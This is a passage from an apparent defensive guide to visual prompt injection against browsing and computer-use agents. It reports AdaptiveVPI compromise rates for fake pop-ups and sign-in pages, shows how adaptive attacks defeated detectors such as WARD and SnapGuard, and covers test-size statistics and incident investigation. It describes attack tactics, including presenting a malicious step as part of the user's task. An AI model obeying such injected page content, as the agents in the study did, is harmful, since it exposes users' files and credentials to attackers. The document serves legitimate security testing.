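| Diversion | Reached the attacker's page | The page's address |
| Engagement | Clicked, typed or otherwise interacted there | The agent's recorded actions |
| Compromise | Requested the file, typed into the sign-in page or granted the permission | Recorded actions and the server's request log |

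The run ends at the first alarm, so only harm that happened before it counts. A download starts with the first click and involves no attacker's page, so it counts only toward compromise. Ordinary code calculates all three measures, without a model as judge.

The researchers first tried the fixed pages, then an adaptive attack in which a language model rewrote the pop-up after each failure. The model received a description of the defence and used the defence's feedback to revise the pop-up. It had at most ten rounds for each page and could change the wording and the background, but not the user's task or the button's destination. The table gives the compromise rates.

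| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed pages | Browser-use agent, adaptive attack | Computer-use agent, fixed pages | Computer-use agent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
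| Average of all defences tested | 81% | 92% | 78% | 92% |

SnapGuard looked by far the best on the fixed pages. But nearly all its alarms came from its check for large smooth areas, so it was reacting to the plainness of the test pages rather than the deception. Once the attacker could change the wording and the background, most of that protection disappeared.

Most of the defences had failed before the attacker adapted anything, so the 92% average is easy to misunderstand. WARD, which flagged every attack in *VPI-Bench*, made almost no difference here. Zhang and colleagues also ran *VPI-Bench*'s pop-ups, which state the attacker's demand openly, and WARD's larger version stopped them all. WARD seems to recognise suspicious demands but not ordinary-looking requests.

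That weakens the case for giving the browsing agent a detector like WARD. Such a detector is still useful against crude attacks, but the company shouldn't rely on it to catch a false notice. Checking each click's destination against the list of approved sites should stop these attacks, though the study didn't test that.

The three measures also help to show whether a defence caused an attack to fail. With no defence, the browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one, but it did nothing there in 15.3% of those runs. A test that recorded only completed harm might have credited a defence with those failures. With SnapGuard, the computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of runs on the fixed pages but never interacted with it, and the alarm logs confirm that SnapGuard was the reason.

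### What retraining a detector cost

The researchers also tried training a detector on the attacks it missed. After further training on the benchmark's attack pages, WARD cut compromise to 0% for both types of agent. But its false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both agents to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. If the shopping agent met 20 harmless pop-ups a day, it would be interrupted about 15 times at the higher rate. The 0% was also measured only on the fixed pages, because the researchers didn't run a new adaptive attack against the retrained detector.

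The original defences also ran on harmless pages, half of which had an ordinary cookie banner. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. The detectors raised none.

### Limits of the 92%

The agents in the main test ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The attack pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average compromise between 84% and 95%, but this test used only pages that had already worked on Qwen. The tests included none of the large commercial models, so the 92% figure may not apply to agents that run on them.

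They also scored the detectors and DeAction by recording runs of the agent without a defence, replaying them and stopping each one at the first alarm. A recording can't show whether DeAction's feedback would have led the agent to a better action. DeAction also ran on the small Qwen model instead of its usual one.

The ten-round limit makes the attack look weaker than it could be, since a determined attacker would try more. The attack also looks stronger than it is because typing any text into the false sign-in page counted as compromise, even if it wasn't the password.

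### Adaptive attacks on text defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for text, most of which had near-zero attack success in the original reports. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences, marking trusted text and repeating the user's request, as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks had succeeded, but more than 95% did after a search program revised them. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. A common trick was to present the malicious step as a requirement of the user's task, much as the false notice does.

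Human testers did better than the search program, which succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios. Participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in all of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and beat each model at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so testers should develop their attacks on the most resistant model they can get.

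A fixed test can be too easy for two reasons. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the standard attacks never changed in response to the defence. In AdaptiveVPI, most defences failed once the attacks no longer contained explicit statements of their goal. A good test set needs both attacks revised in response to the defence and attacks of different kinds.

Neither study tested spending limits, fixed payees or a planner that never receives untrusted material. Their results are a reason not to rely on detectors, warnings or trained resistance alone, but they aren't evidence against restricting what an agent can do.

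### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to treat a rate as plausible as long as that chance is at least 5%. The highest plausible rate then solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, that is 1%. An attacker can make many attempts as well, and the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

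1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes K = 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So even when every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be high enough that a patient attacker would probably get through.

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
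|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Many papers use another formula, the Wilson interval, which gives somewhat higher limits. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports an upper limit of 8.8% for no successes in 40 runs, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports 2.60% for none in 144.

The company can also use the formula to work out how large a test it needs. In the earlier example, 0.4% of 1,000 malicious emails a year succeeded. To support a rate that low, the company would need about 750 attempts without a success, or nearly 1,200 if one of them succeeded. This needn't be expensive. Irarrázaval paid a little over $500 to process about 6,000 emails, and at that price 750 attempts would cost just over $60. Long tasks with many screenshots would cost more.

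The attempts in a test are seldom independent. Thirty runs on each of ten pages give 300 runs but cover only ten pages, and a page that would defeat the agent may not be among them. The 60 harmless runs in AdaptiveVPI came from just 20 pages. A detector that raised no alarms in those runs could still flag nearly 14% of such pages, which is about the false alarm rate that SnapGuard's developers found. Testing new pages is therefore usually more useful than repeating runs on old ones.

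Real attacks aren't independent either, as the results for Claude Mythos Preview over 100 attempts showed. An agent whose weaknesses are confined to a few scenarios would do better than the 63% in the example.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate sample of harmless pages, which are easy to collect. Three days of ordinary browsing at 500 pages a day provide 1,500 pages. If the detector flags none of them, the company can reasonably conclude that the false alarm rate is below 0.2%.

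### Common misreadings

A low attack success rate is easy to overrate if the test used only fixed attacks. A buyer should ask how often the attackers could revise their attempts and whether they knew which defence they faced.

Counting a click as harm exaggerates the danger. In the AdaptiveVPI study, the undefended browser-use agent tried to follow the attacker's instruction in 98.8% of 171 runs on *VPI-Bench*'s pop-ups, but completed the harmful task in 35.1%. It finished 59 of 63 simple uploads, but only one of 108 tasks that also required deleting or editing a file. As in *WASP*, the agent's limited ability may explain the gap, so a useful report gives both figures.

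Testing a defence without harmless controls can hide its drawbacks. If the test had left out harmless pop-ups, the retrained version of WARD would have looked like a complete solution.

Test results go out of date within months. The 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The two tests differ, and zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, but the February figure is probably a poor guide to a current model. We also can't assume that Opus 5 resists AdaptiveVPI's pages, because the study didn't include it.

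Some developers publish few results that can be compared. In safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found a single prompt injection score from OpenAI, which covered one kind of use and known attacks. It found no injection results for Google's Gemini.

### Investigating an incident

Suppose an employee notices that the mail system has prepared a draft sending last month's invoices to a stranger. The banner may be the cause, but so may a software fault or an ambiguous request. The company can settle the question only if it saved the right records at the time:

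1. The exact image the model received after preprocessing, along with the original file.
2. The complete request, including the standing instructions, the employee's words, the history and any extracted text.
3. The versions of the model, the detector and the resizing software, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.
4. Every action the system took or proposed, every approval, and the state of the account before and after.

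Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping most of these. They point out that the public documents on EchoLeak describe what happened but leave out the details needed to explain why Copilot complied. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* adds that software should record both the model name it requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may not always refer to the same model. The logs should be stored where the agent can't change them, since a log that anyone can edit is not evidence, as *NovaFabric* (2026) argues.

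These records contain customers' data, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that extensive logging conflicts with the duty to keep as little personal data as possible. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records for a default period, and longer for incidents and riskier uses such as online purchases. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days as an example.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends starting an investigation with a timeline of what the system did, before trying to explain it. The model's written reasoning can suggest a cause, but it doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

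Next, the testers replay the saved request in the sandbox, perhaps 20 times, with the same versions. They then change one thing and replay it again, an approach *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) describes for agents in general. If the forbidden draft appears in 12 of 20 unchanged runs and in none of 20 runs with the small print covered, the small print almost certainly caused it. If the draft appears about as often in both sets, the cause is probably elsewhere. If covering the small print makes no difference but replacing the whole picture with the supplier's clean copy does, the pixels may contain a perturbation.

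If the replay never reproduces the draft, the banner could still be the cause, because a draft that appears in nearly 14% of runs could still fail to appear in 20. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model, in which case the replay tests only its replacement. For the browsing agent, the advert will probably be gone by the time of the replay. The saved screenshots are enough to replay the model's choice of where to click, but an investigator can't tell where the button led unless the software recorded the address.

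Once the testers know the cause, they can add the case and a harmless version of it to the company's test set. They should rerun both whenever the model, the resizing software or a defence changes.
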